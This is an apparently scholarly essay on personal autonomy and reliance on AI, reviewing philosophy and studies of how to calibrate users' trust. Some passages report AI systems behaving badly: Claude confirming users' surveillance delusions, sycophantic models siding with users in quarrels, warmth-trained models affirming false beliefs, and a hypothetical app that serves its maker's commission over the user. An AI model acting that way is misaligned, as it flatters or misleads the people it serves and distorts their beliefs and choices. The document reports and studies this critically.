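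Relational accounts hold that a person's autonomy depends partly on other people and surroundings. Christman (2025) mentions Joel Anderson's work on the social "scaffolding" of autonomy, which draws on social models of disability and counts buildings and technology as scaffolding. For example, depending on a screen reader makes a blind man more autonomous if it lets him manage his own bank account, when he might otherwise have to show his statements to a neighbour.

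Some relational theorists go further and hold that nobody who lives under another's command is autonomous, even if she chose that life freely. Their opponents reply that this reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of, and would deny it to a contented nun. The philosopher Paul Benson adds only that an autonomous person must be in a position to trust her own ability to decide. A doctor who has lost confidence in her diagnoses after years of using an AI system may lack this trust even if her skill is intact.

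### One task and a whole life

A person can govern her life in general but not in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be helpless only about smoking. People also give up control of a task on purpose. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, accept that a programmer who codes better with an AI assistant may have lost nothing that matters, even if she can no longer code as well alone. They think people often give up autonomy in one task to gain more in pursuing their larger goals. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values much more serious than losing control over coding or mental arithmetic.

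Both refusing and accepting AI's help can reduce a person's control over her life. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that as choices multiply, people who decline the help may become too overwhelmed to act effectively, while those who accept it risk letting whoever frames their choices set their priorities.

Suppose a woman spends six evenings a year on her tax return and would rather spend them painting. If a program does the return, she understands her taxes less but has more of the life she wants. Now suppose she makes thirty such trades, each saving her an hour a week, and then asks the program how to spend the thirty hours. Even if each trade was sensible by itself, handing over tasks serves her autonomy only if she still decides how to spend at least some of the time it frees, and which tasks to hand over or take back.

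### Whether missing failure signals reduce autonomy

Buijsman and colleagues argue that many AI systems reduce their users' autonomy in the very decisions they support. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To govern herself in some domain, a person must be able to track whether her decisions there advance her values.
2. Tracking this depends on failure signals, which make her doubt an output and examine it more carefully.
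3. Opaque AI systems mostly lack such signals, so she cannot tell when to follow them and when to question them.
4. Her autonomy in that domain is therefore lower.

Most tools give signs when they are not working properly. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn its known faults, and they pause a scan when they see that the patient is not holding his breath. When Boeing's 737 Max failed in ways its pilots could neither identify nor correct, people recognised this as a serious design error.

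An image-recognition system may mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas, and its user cannot tell that it relies on colour. Its confidence score may not help, because such systems can assign high confidence to badly wrong answers. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this harms metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A user who feels sure when she should feel doubtful will continue without hesitation as her decisions move further from what she wants.

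Someone who delegates decisions and audits the results is a difficult case for this argument. Suppose the director of a charity uses an opaque program to decide 1,000 small grant applications a month. She cannot tell whether a decision is wrong just by looking at it. But every month she picks 100 at random, and her colleagues decide them again by hand according to the charity's aims. If they disagree with the program on six, its error rate is probably between about 3% and 12%. She has resolved to stop using the program if they ever disagree on more than 15. She can therefore track whether it serves the charity's values, and act on what she learns, even though no output comes with a warning that it is wrong.

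The first premise is therefore ambiguous. If self-government requires tracking every decision, the director lacks it, but so do most managers and investors. If it requires tracking how decisions turn out overall, she has it.

Buijsman and colleagues could reply that the director has given up autonomy in one domain, deciding on individual grants, to exercise it in another, setting the policy for them. This seems right, but it makes their conclusion less alarming, because many people would gladly make that exchange. The exchange is worse for a grants officer who has to accept the program's decisions one at a time and defend them to applicants, without an audit of how often they are wrong.

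Auditing also requires many similar decisions, a way to score them, and time to change course. Someone who asks an AI model whether to leave her husband will make that decision once, so she has no sample to check, and the right answer depends partly on what she values. The argument is most persuasive for decisions like hers.

A system without failure signals lowers a user's autonomy only if it leaves her less able to track her decisions than she was before. The argument therefore also needs a comparison with how people manage alone, since human judgement often fails without warning too. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, even the people without a chatbot were overconfident. Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to rely on AI to the right degree, but this evidence does not show whether the same people would be any better at doubting their own judgement when it is wrong.

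Frankfurt's view of free will offers a reason why tracking matters even if the decisions serve the user's values. He thought, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that a person could lack free will even when her will matched the will she wanted, if she was aware that the match was not her own doing. A user whose opaque adviser happens to suit her is in a similar position. Her life may go well, but she could not notice if it began to go badly.

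### Binding oneself in advance

A person may judge every output of a system correctly and still fail to do what she has decided to do. Self-control is the ability to keep one's conduct and thinking in line with one's considered aims despite contrary impulses or habits. People sometimes exercise it by giving up control over a decision, which is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomy means keeping one's options open.

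The classic example of binding oneself is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their song lured sailors to their deaths. He blocked his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begged for release. When he heard the song he did beg, and they followed his orders. The political theorist Jon Elster took the story as his model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), where he defined binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The first decision has to start a process in the outside world, so a resolution alone does not count.

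Dworkin thought Ulysses gave up liberty but kept his autonomy, because the ropes held him to his own plan. In a milder case from Frankfurt's essay, a doctor who treats addicts wants to know what it is like to crave the drug but does not want to take it. He may prudently arrange things so that he could not satisfy the craving if he developed it.

The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples of modern ways people constrain their own later behaviour, from placing an alarm clock across the room to attending a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. Patients could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would post it if a random test showed that they had taken cocaine. One doctor's letter asked the state medical board to revoke his licence.

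Schelling also worried about which wish others should respect. He discussed a woman who asks her doctor in advance to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth, then begs for it in labour. An earlier, calmer wish, like the one Ulysses's crew obeyed, can be less authentic than a later one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss points out that acting on a whim sometimes expresses a person's deepest cares better than acting on reflection. A man who has bound himself to work every weekend may express what he cares about most when he breaks the rule to see his children.

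In *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2010), Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson argue that what looks like willpower depends heavily on how people arrange their surroundings. A student who works in the library because her friends are working there has found a good way to control herself, and it would be odd to give her less credit than someone who forces himself to work at home. The phrase "extended will" recalls extended cognition, but working in the library helps her control herself whether or not it is literally part of her will.

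If self-control depends partly on outside supports, whoever can remove those supports can weaken a person's self-control without changing anything inside her head. For example, a shop that lets customers buy with one tap removes the delay in which some of them would have changed their minds.

### An app that blocks spending

Ruth is saving for a flat, but late at night she buys things on her phone that she regrets in the morning. She gives an app control of her bank card. The app declines purchases it predicts she will regret, and she cannot see how it makes those predictions.

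Suppose a spending app declines 22 of Ruth's purchases in a month. When she reviews the list, she still wants four of the items, and her bank statement shows two other purchases she wishes the app had stopped. She can find these mistakes without understanding how the app works or waiting for an outside test, such as the biopsy a radiologist usually needs, because a mistake here is a decision that does not fit her own aims.

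In the simplest version, Ruth chose the aim and the monthly limit, and exempted medicines, travel and repairs. Any change to the settings takes effect after two days. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) helps explain why she still seems to be in charge. In their terms, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. She makes the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. It responds to reasons if it recognises them in an intelligible pattern and would lead to a different action in at least some cases where there was good reason for one.

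Fischer and Ravizza had processes such as deliberation and habit in mind, so applying their account to Ruth and her app together is a stretch, but it gives sensible results. If her boiler breaks at midnight, the exemption for repairs lets her pay a plumber, so the arrangement responds to a good reason. An app that blocked everything would leave her with no control then. She might still be responsible for the result because she set the app up, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. But she would be responsible only for results she could reasonably have foreseen.

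Now suppose the app rewrites its own rules as it learns. After six months, it starts declining Ruth's train tickets to her sister's town, despite the exemption for travel, because she tends to overspend in the week after a visit. The prediction may be accurate, but Ruth never wanted to save money by seeing less of her sister.

In a 2018 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven built on Fischer and Ravizza's work to set two conditions for meaningful human control of systems such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

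The app that blocks train tickets fails the tracking condition because it responds to Ruth's spending but not to her reasons for it. If nobody at the company foresaw this block either, the app probably fails the tracing condition too. Learning need not cause these failures. If the app had noticed that most of her regretted purchases happened on Fridays and become stricter on Fridays, it would have followed her reasons more closely than its original rules did. She would keep more control if it told her about each new rule in the morning and dropped any she rejected.

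In the last version, the app is free because its maker earns commission from certain shops, and it declines late-night purchases everywhere except at those shops. Ruth used to waste £200 a month and now wastes £120, so she saves more by relying on the app than by using no app. The company's managers know exactly what the app does and accept responsibility for it, and it responds closely to their reasons. The company is plainly in control of the app, and Ruth is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions can show that she lacks control only if her reasons, rather than the company's commission, count as the relevant ones. With weapons, people worry that nobody is in control, which makes it easy to overlook the question of whose control would be good enough.

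### The provider's unused power

Fischer and Ravizza illustrate guidance control with Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She turns right, and her instructor, who could have overridden her, does nothing. Fischer and Ravizza hold that Sally controls the turn, even though she could not have taken the car anywhere the instructor did not allow. By the same reasoning, Ruth controls her spending even if the provider could change the app's rules tonight, as long as it does not.

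Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he ever does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him. Similarly, a user may be delighted with an app even though she can use it as she likes only because whoever controls it lets her.

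A provider can also influence Ruth's choices without blocking anything, by changing which option she gets if she does nothing, as employers do when they enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus fears that AI could use such framing on a scale that amounts to "a kind of soft totalitarianism". But he notes that reliable framing effects are hard to find, and that some researchers see no evidence for nudges of this kind once they correct for the tendency to publish positive results. This influence may therefore be weaker than he fears, though the provider can certainly change what the app declines.

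Ruth's app has to be hard to escape in the moment, because an app that she could delete at midnight would not stop her from shopping at midnight. This puts her in someone else's power for a while. Being able to delete an app answers much of that worry for ordinary software, but it would defeat the purpose of an app meant for self-control.

Ulysses was also at the mercy of his crew once he was tied to the mast, but he had set the terms. The crew held him for a limited time, under his orders, and would probably have died with him if they had failed. Ruth could have similar protection if the contract let her leave after two days and barred the provider from changing the rules without her consent. A court or regulator would have to enforce these terms, because a promise that the provider can withdraw at will does not reduce its power over her.

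The objection can also apply too broadly, since Ruth's bank could freeze her account and her electricity company could cut her off. Republican philosophers answer that law and competition check these powers, so the companies cannot use them at will. On this view, dependence on an AI provider is worse than dependence on a bank only to the extent that the provider faces weaker checks. Many philosophers would add that domination threatens Ruth's freedom but not her autonomy, since her aims are still her own. Those who think that nobody under another's command is autonomous would disagree.

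Giving users the formal power to reject a system's advice does not remove domination either. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Doctors can prescribe more than it advises, but they risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licences and even being prosecuted. So a doctor who sees that the system is wrong about a patient may well follow it anyway.

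### Endorsement on reflection

Asking the user is a natural way to settle disputes about autonomy. If Ruth thinks carefully about her app and approves of it, outsiders seem to have little ground to say that it controls her. By this test, a neighbour who would hate the app is equally right to refuse it. The test also explains why the patient with a pacemaker still governs himself.

But the system may have produced the approval. Watson raised this problem for Frankfurt's view using the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it assigns them. These citizens may well want to have the desires they have. Asking whether they also approve of their approval does not help, because the state could have shaped that too, as it could at every further level.

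Some experiments suggest that AI systems can shift people's opinions without their noticing. In one by Jakesch and colleagues, described by Buijsman and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a language model that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards the model's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model noticed its bias, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors in a later task without it.

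Buijsman and colleagues suggest that such shifts could accumulate until people hold values they would not have accepted if they had noticed the change. They think this would be harder to repair than lost competence, because a person whose values have changed may not want the old ones back. The fear is reasonable, but the experiments measured an opinion about social media and errors on images, soon after people had used the system. They do not show that anyone's deeper values changed or that a shift lasted for years.

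Outside influence alone cannot make a value inauthentic. Parents shape their children's values long before the children can object, and a woman's love of music can still be her own if it came from her father singing to her. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a person must at least be able to become aware of a change in her values, so that she can judge whether it fits her central commitments. Christman goes further and requires that she would not have resisted the change. If Ruth learns about the commission and still wants the app because £80 a month is worth it to her, her approval counts for much more than it did before.

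Ruth cannot rule out by introspection that the app has also changed how she reacts to the news. She can look for evidence the app could not have influenced, such as a note about her aims that she wrote before installing it, or her sister's opinion. If her approval comes only from using the app, it adds little to what she would believe anyway, just as the diagnostic program adds little when its result matches the radiologist's because both are based on the same bright spot.

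### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for threats to autonomy in about 1.5 million conversations between people and the AI model Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her values, or her actions do not fit those values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is too busy to write to the council might let an AI model draft a letter that misstates her position.

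Under this definition, losing a skill or deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver, for example, is not disempowered. But the definition counts false beliefs as disempowering, so it also covers some cases where the only failure is inaccuracy.

The researchers could not see users' values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation that passed an initial screening. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary:

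| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under organised surveillance, called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (9.5% in Anthropic's summary), compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

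A conversation can be rated as having high potential for harm without any harm occurring. The rating for actions rises as a user hands over more decisions, so it could flag an exhausted carer who sensibly lets Claude plan her week. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that she had acted against her values. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect harm only if it showed in the same conversation. They would probably miss a user who realised a year later that she had ended a good relationship.

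Regret is also an uncertain sign of lost authenticity. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But many of the messages had led to rejection or a quarrel, and people also disown messages they wrote themselves when the outcome is bad.

The rates are less precise than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe, so if the model had rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, about half of the severe group would be errors. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person who gradually hands over more of her life.

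Users mostly sought this kind of help, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepting the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that they ceded their judgement voluntarily, not under pressure from Claude. This matters for blame, but people can cede their judgement without noticing how much they have given away, so it does not settle whether these users governed themselves.

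In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to changes in Claude, its users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Training a model to win approval might therefore encourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented prompts, using a preference model, a program trained to score answers as people would. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

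Approval ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Most users in the second group still held those beliefs. A provider that relied on ratings would therefore notice the harm to a woman who regretted sending a message, but miss the harm to a man who had cut off his family because Claude agreed that they were spying on him.

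## What helps users rely appropriately

The man who cut off his family because Claude agreed with him needed a way to tell that this answer was wrong. Doubting everything Claude wrote might have protected him, but he would also have lost its good answers. Many proposed remedies for over-reliance make users doubt good and bad answers alike, and a careless test can make these remedies look better than they are.

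A remedy helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong ones. Suppose a program gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its user accepts 90% of each. After a stern warning, she accepts 70% of each. She now accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but she also accepts 56 right answers instead of 72, and she is no better at telling which answers to doubt. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would still count the warning as a success.

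Nearly all the evidence on remedies comes from short experiments. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities and found no field studies among them. They also say that the way researchers measured trust often makes it hard to tell what effect a remedy had.

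### Explanations

A user who sees a program's reasons should be able to reject an answer that rests on bad ones. In many early studies, explanations made people more accurate, but the programs in those studies were much better at the task than the people. In one study of spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and about 75% with the program's help, while the program alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made participants agree with the program more often would have helped them, whether or not they understood its reasons.

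*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions that the program answered about as accurately as people did. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the program's help saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the answer.

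On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the program 84%. People who saw the program's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and also seeing an explanation didn't improve on that (about 88%). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the program's chosen answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations mostly made people agree with the program more. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the program's mistakes themselves.

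Bansal and colleagues also showed participants the case for the other answer whenever the program's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with those low-confidence answers less often, as one would want, but their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because doubting an answer did not help them find the right one.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people ignore an explanation when checking it takes as much work as doing the task. They asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

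In the largest mazes, people who saw the highlighted path followed fewer wrong suggestions. In the small and medium mazes, the path made no detectable difference, presumably because solving the maze was not much harder than checking the path. In further experiments, explanations helped more when they were easier to check (a highlighted path is easier than a list such as "left, up, right"). People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more money.

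The maze experiments support explanations that let users verify an answer, such as a quotation with its page number or a calculation they can repeat. Anyone can confirm that a maze exit is correct by tracing the path to it. The word "delicious" in a beer review is only some evidence that the reviewer liked the beer, because the review may still end negatively. The maze experiments also never included a false path that looked valid, whereas a chatbot can give a fluent explanation for a false answer with no visible gap. Reading such an explanation takes time and reveals few errors.

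*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. It found that explanations often made a system more acceptable without improving people's decisions, and concluded that it was better to focus on getting people to verify more. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who knew that the system could make errors checked more, but making them responsible for the outcome had no significant effect. People also spent less time on the details when the system gave each candidate one overall score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality.

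In that experiment, people who checked less showed more automation bias. This doesn't show that checking more would have reduced their bias, since careful people may both check more and make fewer mistakes. The review also describes explanations that failed because they were too complex in some studies and too simple in others. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, an explanation's level of detail matters less than whether it makes checking faster.

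### Confidence signals

A program could instead tell users how sure it is. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches its record, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. But calibration alone does not help users decide which answers to trust. A program that is right on 70 of 100 questions and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its users cannot tell which 30 answers are wrong. Another program might also get 70 right, but report 95% confidence on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 33% on the other 40, of which 13 are right. Its users could find 27 of the 30 errors by checking only those 40 answers.

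*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how people respond to confidence labels. The 184 participants each tried 20 logic puzzles. After each one, they saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high when the answer was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

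Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on puzzles with misleading ones. They were especially likely to reject a correct answer labelled "low", so a program that understates its confidence can also do harm.

These results show that people follow confidence labels, but not that labels improve their decisions, because nobody saw the AI's answers without labels. The label was right for eight of the 15 puzzles marked high or low, barely better than chance, so anyone who followed the labels would do well on about half of those puzzles and badly on the rest. Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label was right (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues think they may have sensed the mismatches. But the two groups contained different puzzles, which could explain such a small difference.

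They also cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. Overstatement can help when people give good advice too little weight, as the ChatBench workers did, because it raises their reliance in general. It would worsen the decisions of users who already trusted the AI enough. Users who discovered the exaggeration would also have good reason to ignore its confidence figures from then on.

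### Friction

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call devices that do this cognitive forcing functions, and some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", come from hospitals and aviation. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such devices in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a good substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, and was wrong a quarter of the time. Depending on the device, people had to ask for the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The study found no detectable difference between the three devices.

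The table shows the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient. The last row is derived from the other two rows and is approximate.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. Their accuracy rose 19 points where the AI was wrong and fell about 5 points where it was right, so they became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, although their total accuracy hardly changed. Wrong suggestions had made people less accurate than those who had no AI, and forcing closed less than half of that gap.

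The value of this trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with other systems, forcing would leave overall accuracy unchanged when about one suggestion in five was wrong. With an AI that was wrong one time in 20, it would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. Designers of very accurate systems therefore need to limit friction to the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were.

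In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants rated the forcing versions as more complex but liked them only slightly less (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), a difference that chance could explain. The study nonetheless has a reputation for showing that people dislike friction. More troubling, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. On wrong suggestions, forcing clearly helped people who enjoy hard thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"), but the gain for everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance.

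Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions doctors who tire of alerts.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested friction in a setting closer to the coding agent's. The study gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Three of the tasks had planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify what each step of the plan assumed, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

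People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The paper's claim that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Users considered the "what if" question more helpful, although those who answered it did worse.

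The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the paper's raw figures, but the lowest in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people. People also did better on the flawed drafts in the model, but worse in the raw figures. This may be because the model counted errors as successes. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, the result is a reason to try the question about assumptions, but only weak evidence that it works.

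### Practice

Users can learn that a system errs by seeing it fail during training or, to some extent, by being warned. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested both methods on engineering students who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated plant. Students who had experienced failures in training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures could happen, though this did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

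It probably matters which failures trainers show users. If they plant errors in one answer out of five and the real system errs once in a hundred, they will teach people to distrust it too much. Showing where the system fails is more useful, since the user with 700 cases needed to learn which ones were hard for the program. General feedback on trust seems less useful. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Tatasciore and Loft (2025) in which feedback meant to correct people's trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

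People can also practise judging for themselves by deciding before they see the advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people read witness statements and judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI. In the first experiment, the AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Wrong advice harmed people's judgements most when they saw it before making their own.

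Part of this result was unavoidable, because advice could not have misled people who had not yet seen it. A harder test is whether people who have formed their own view then overrule the AI. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen that did let people revise their judgments. People who judged a defendant's risk before seeing the program's estimate made more accurate final judgments than those who saw the estimate first or never saw it.

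Public agencies often use the opposite order. In Catalonia, officials see a prisoner's risk level from a program called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. (That doesn't prove that they should disagree much more often, since even a good program will be wrong about most of the people it flags if few prisoners reoffend.)

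However, deciding first takes as long as doing the task alone, so it suits a doctor with one difficult scan better than a caseworker with four minutes. People may also defend their first answers too stubbornly, as the clinicians in Campagner's study seem to have done. And if the AI agrees with a wrong first answer, they can become more complacent.

Working without the system from time to time may preserve skill and vigilance. In older flight simulation studies, operators monitored automation better after briefly doing the task themselves. But users who have picked up the system's mistakes, as Vicente and Matute's participants did in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, also need someone to show them the right answers.

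### How an AI model's conduct affects reliance

Besides training and interfaces, the way an AI model words its answers can affect how much users trust it. *Who Does What?* cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model was right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

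Training a model to say when it is likely to be wrong is one of the few remedies with evidence that it helps users tell correct answers from wrong ones, and it adds no work for them. It depends on the model having some internal sign of its errors and learning to express it. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, readers can't tell which answers to check.

Models that agree too readily cause a different problem. Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. People who talked to a model that took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

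When a model agrees with most users whether or not they are right, its agreement carries very little information. Suppose it agrees with 95% of users who are right and 90% of users who are wrong. A user who started with even odds of being right should move only to odds of 95 to 90, or a probability of about 51%. If she treats its agreement like that of an impartial friend, she will become far more certain than she should, and further conversation with the same model will not correct her.

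A human-like manner may also increase trust. Earlier work had linked the two, so Vasconcelos and colleagues called their program simply "the AI". The evidence on dependence is more complicated. Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot with text or one of two voices for four weeks. At first, the voices seemed to go with less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used any of the chatbots more were also more dependent on them. However, participants chose how much to use them, so dependence may have increased use as well as use increasing dependence.

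Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five language models this way, the models' error rates rose by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on several tasks. The warmer models also confirmed more of users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. If people trust warmer models more, this training would increase their trust while making the models less reliable.

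Finally, a model can teach by giving hints instead of answers. Hints did less harm to the Turkish pupils' learning, but they can make answers harder to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which a partial solution helped people reject wrong answers, and a complete solution helped them more. A student who wants to learn algebra should therefore get a different reply from an accountant who wants to verify a total, even if they type the same question.

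### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave, including rules on reliance. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage them to use it more than is good for them. It treats reliance as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should act differently if she has said she wants to improve. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether AI deserves it, as trust in a good encyclopedia does.

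OpenAI's Model Spec has more specific rules on several of these points. It tells models to avoid sycophancy and to express uncertainty when the uncertainty should affect what the user does. It ranks possible responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A section OpenAI added in October 2025 tells models to support people's ties to others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

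Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents agree on flattery and on honesty about uncertainty. Anthropic's test, whether the user would endorse the reliance on reflection, covers more kinds of reliance, including the kind that leads to lost skill. But a model often cannot determine what a user would endorse, and the user's later approval may be a result of the reliance. OpenAI's ranking is easier to score, but it rewards a model for sounding sure when it is right, which helps users only if the model can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

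Rules of this kind describe what a company wants its model to do. They are poor evidence of what the model actually does, particularly since users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave high ratings to many of the conversations the rules are meant to prevent.

### Whether friction is paternalistic

Adults who ask for an answer may resent a program that makes them wait, guess first or sit through a lesson. They may have good reasons for wanting the answer quickly, and a designer who overrides those reasons for the users' own good treats them like children. For example, a prompt meant for beginners wastes the time of an experienced lawyer who has already checked a citation.

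One response is to let users choose how much help and friction they get. The programmer could ask for complete code on a deadline and hints at the weekend. This respects her aims and gives the model information that isn't evident from her questions.

But people do not always choose the friction that helps them. The users Ghosh and colleagues studied preferred the question that was associated with worse results, and people who take the most mental shortcuts may be the first to turn prompts off. Choosing in advance partly solves this problem. A student can decide on Sunday that her assistant will give only hints until Friday's exam, much as Ruth set her spending limit before the evening when she would want to break it. If the student can cancel the setting only after a delay, the friction helps her keep to her own decision.

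The objection is also much weaker when people other than the user bear the harm. A hospital that makes radiologists record their own reading before they see the program's is protecting patients, and a radiologist's dislike of the extra step is not enough reason to drop it. The hospital should still have to show that the step catches errors.

### Choosing remedies for a coding agent

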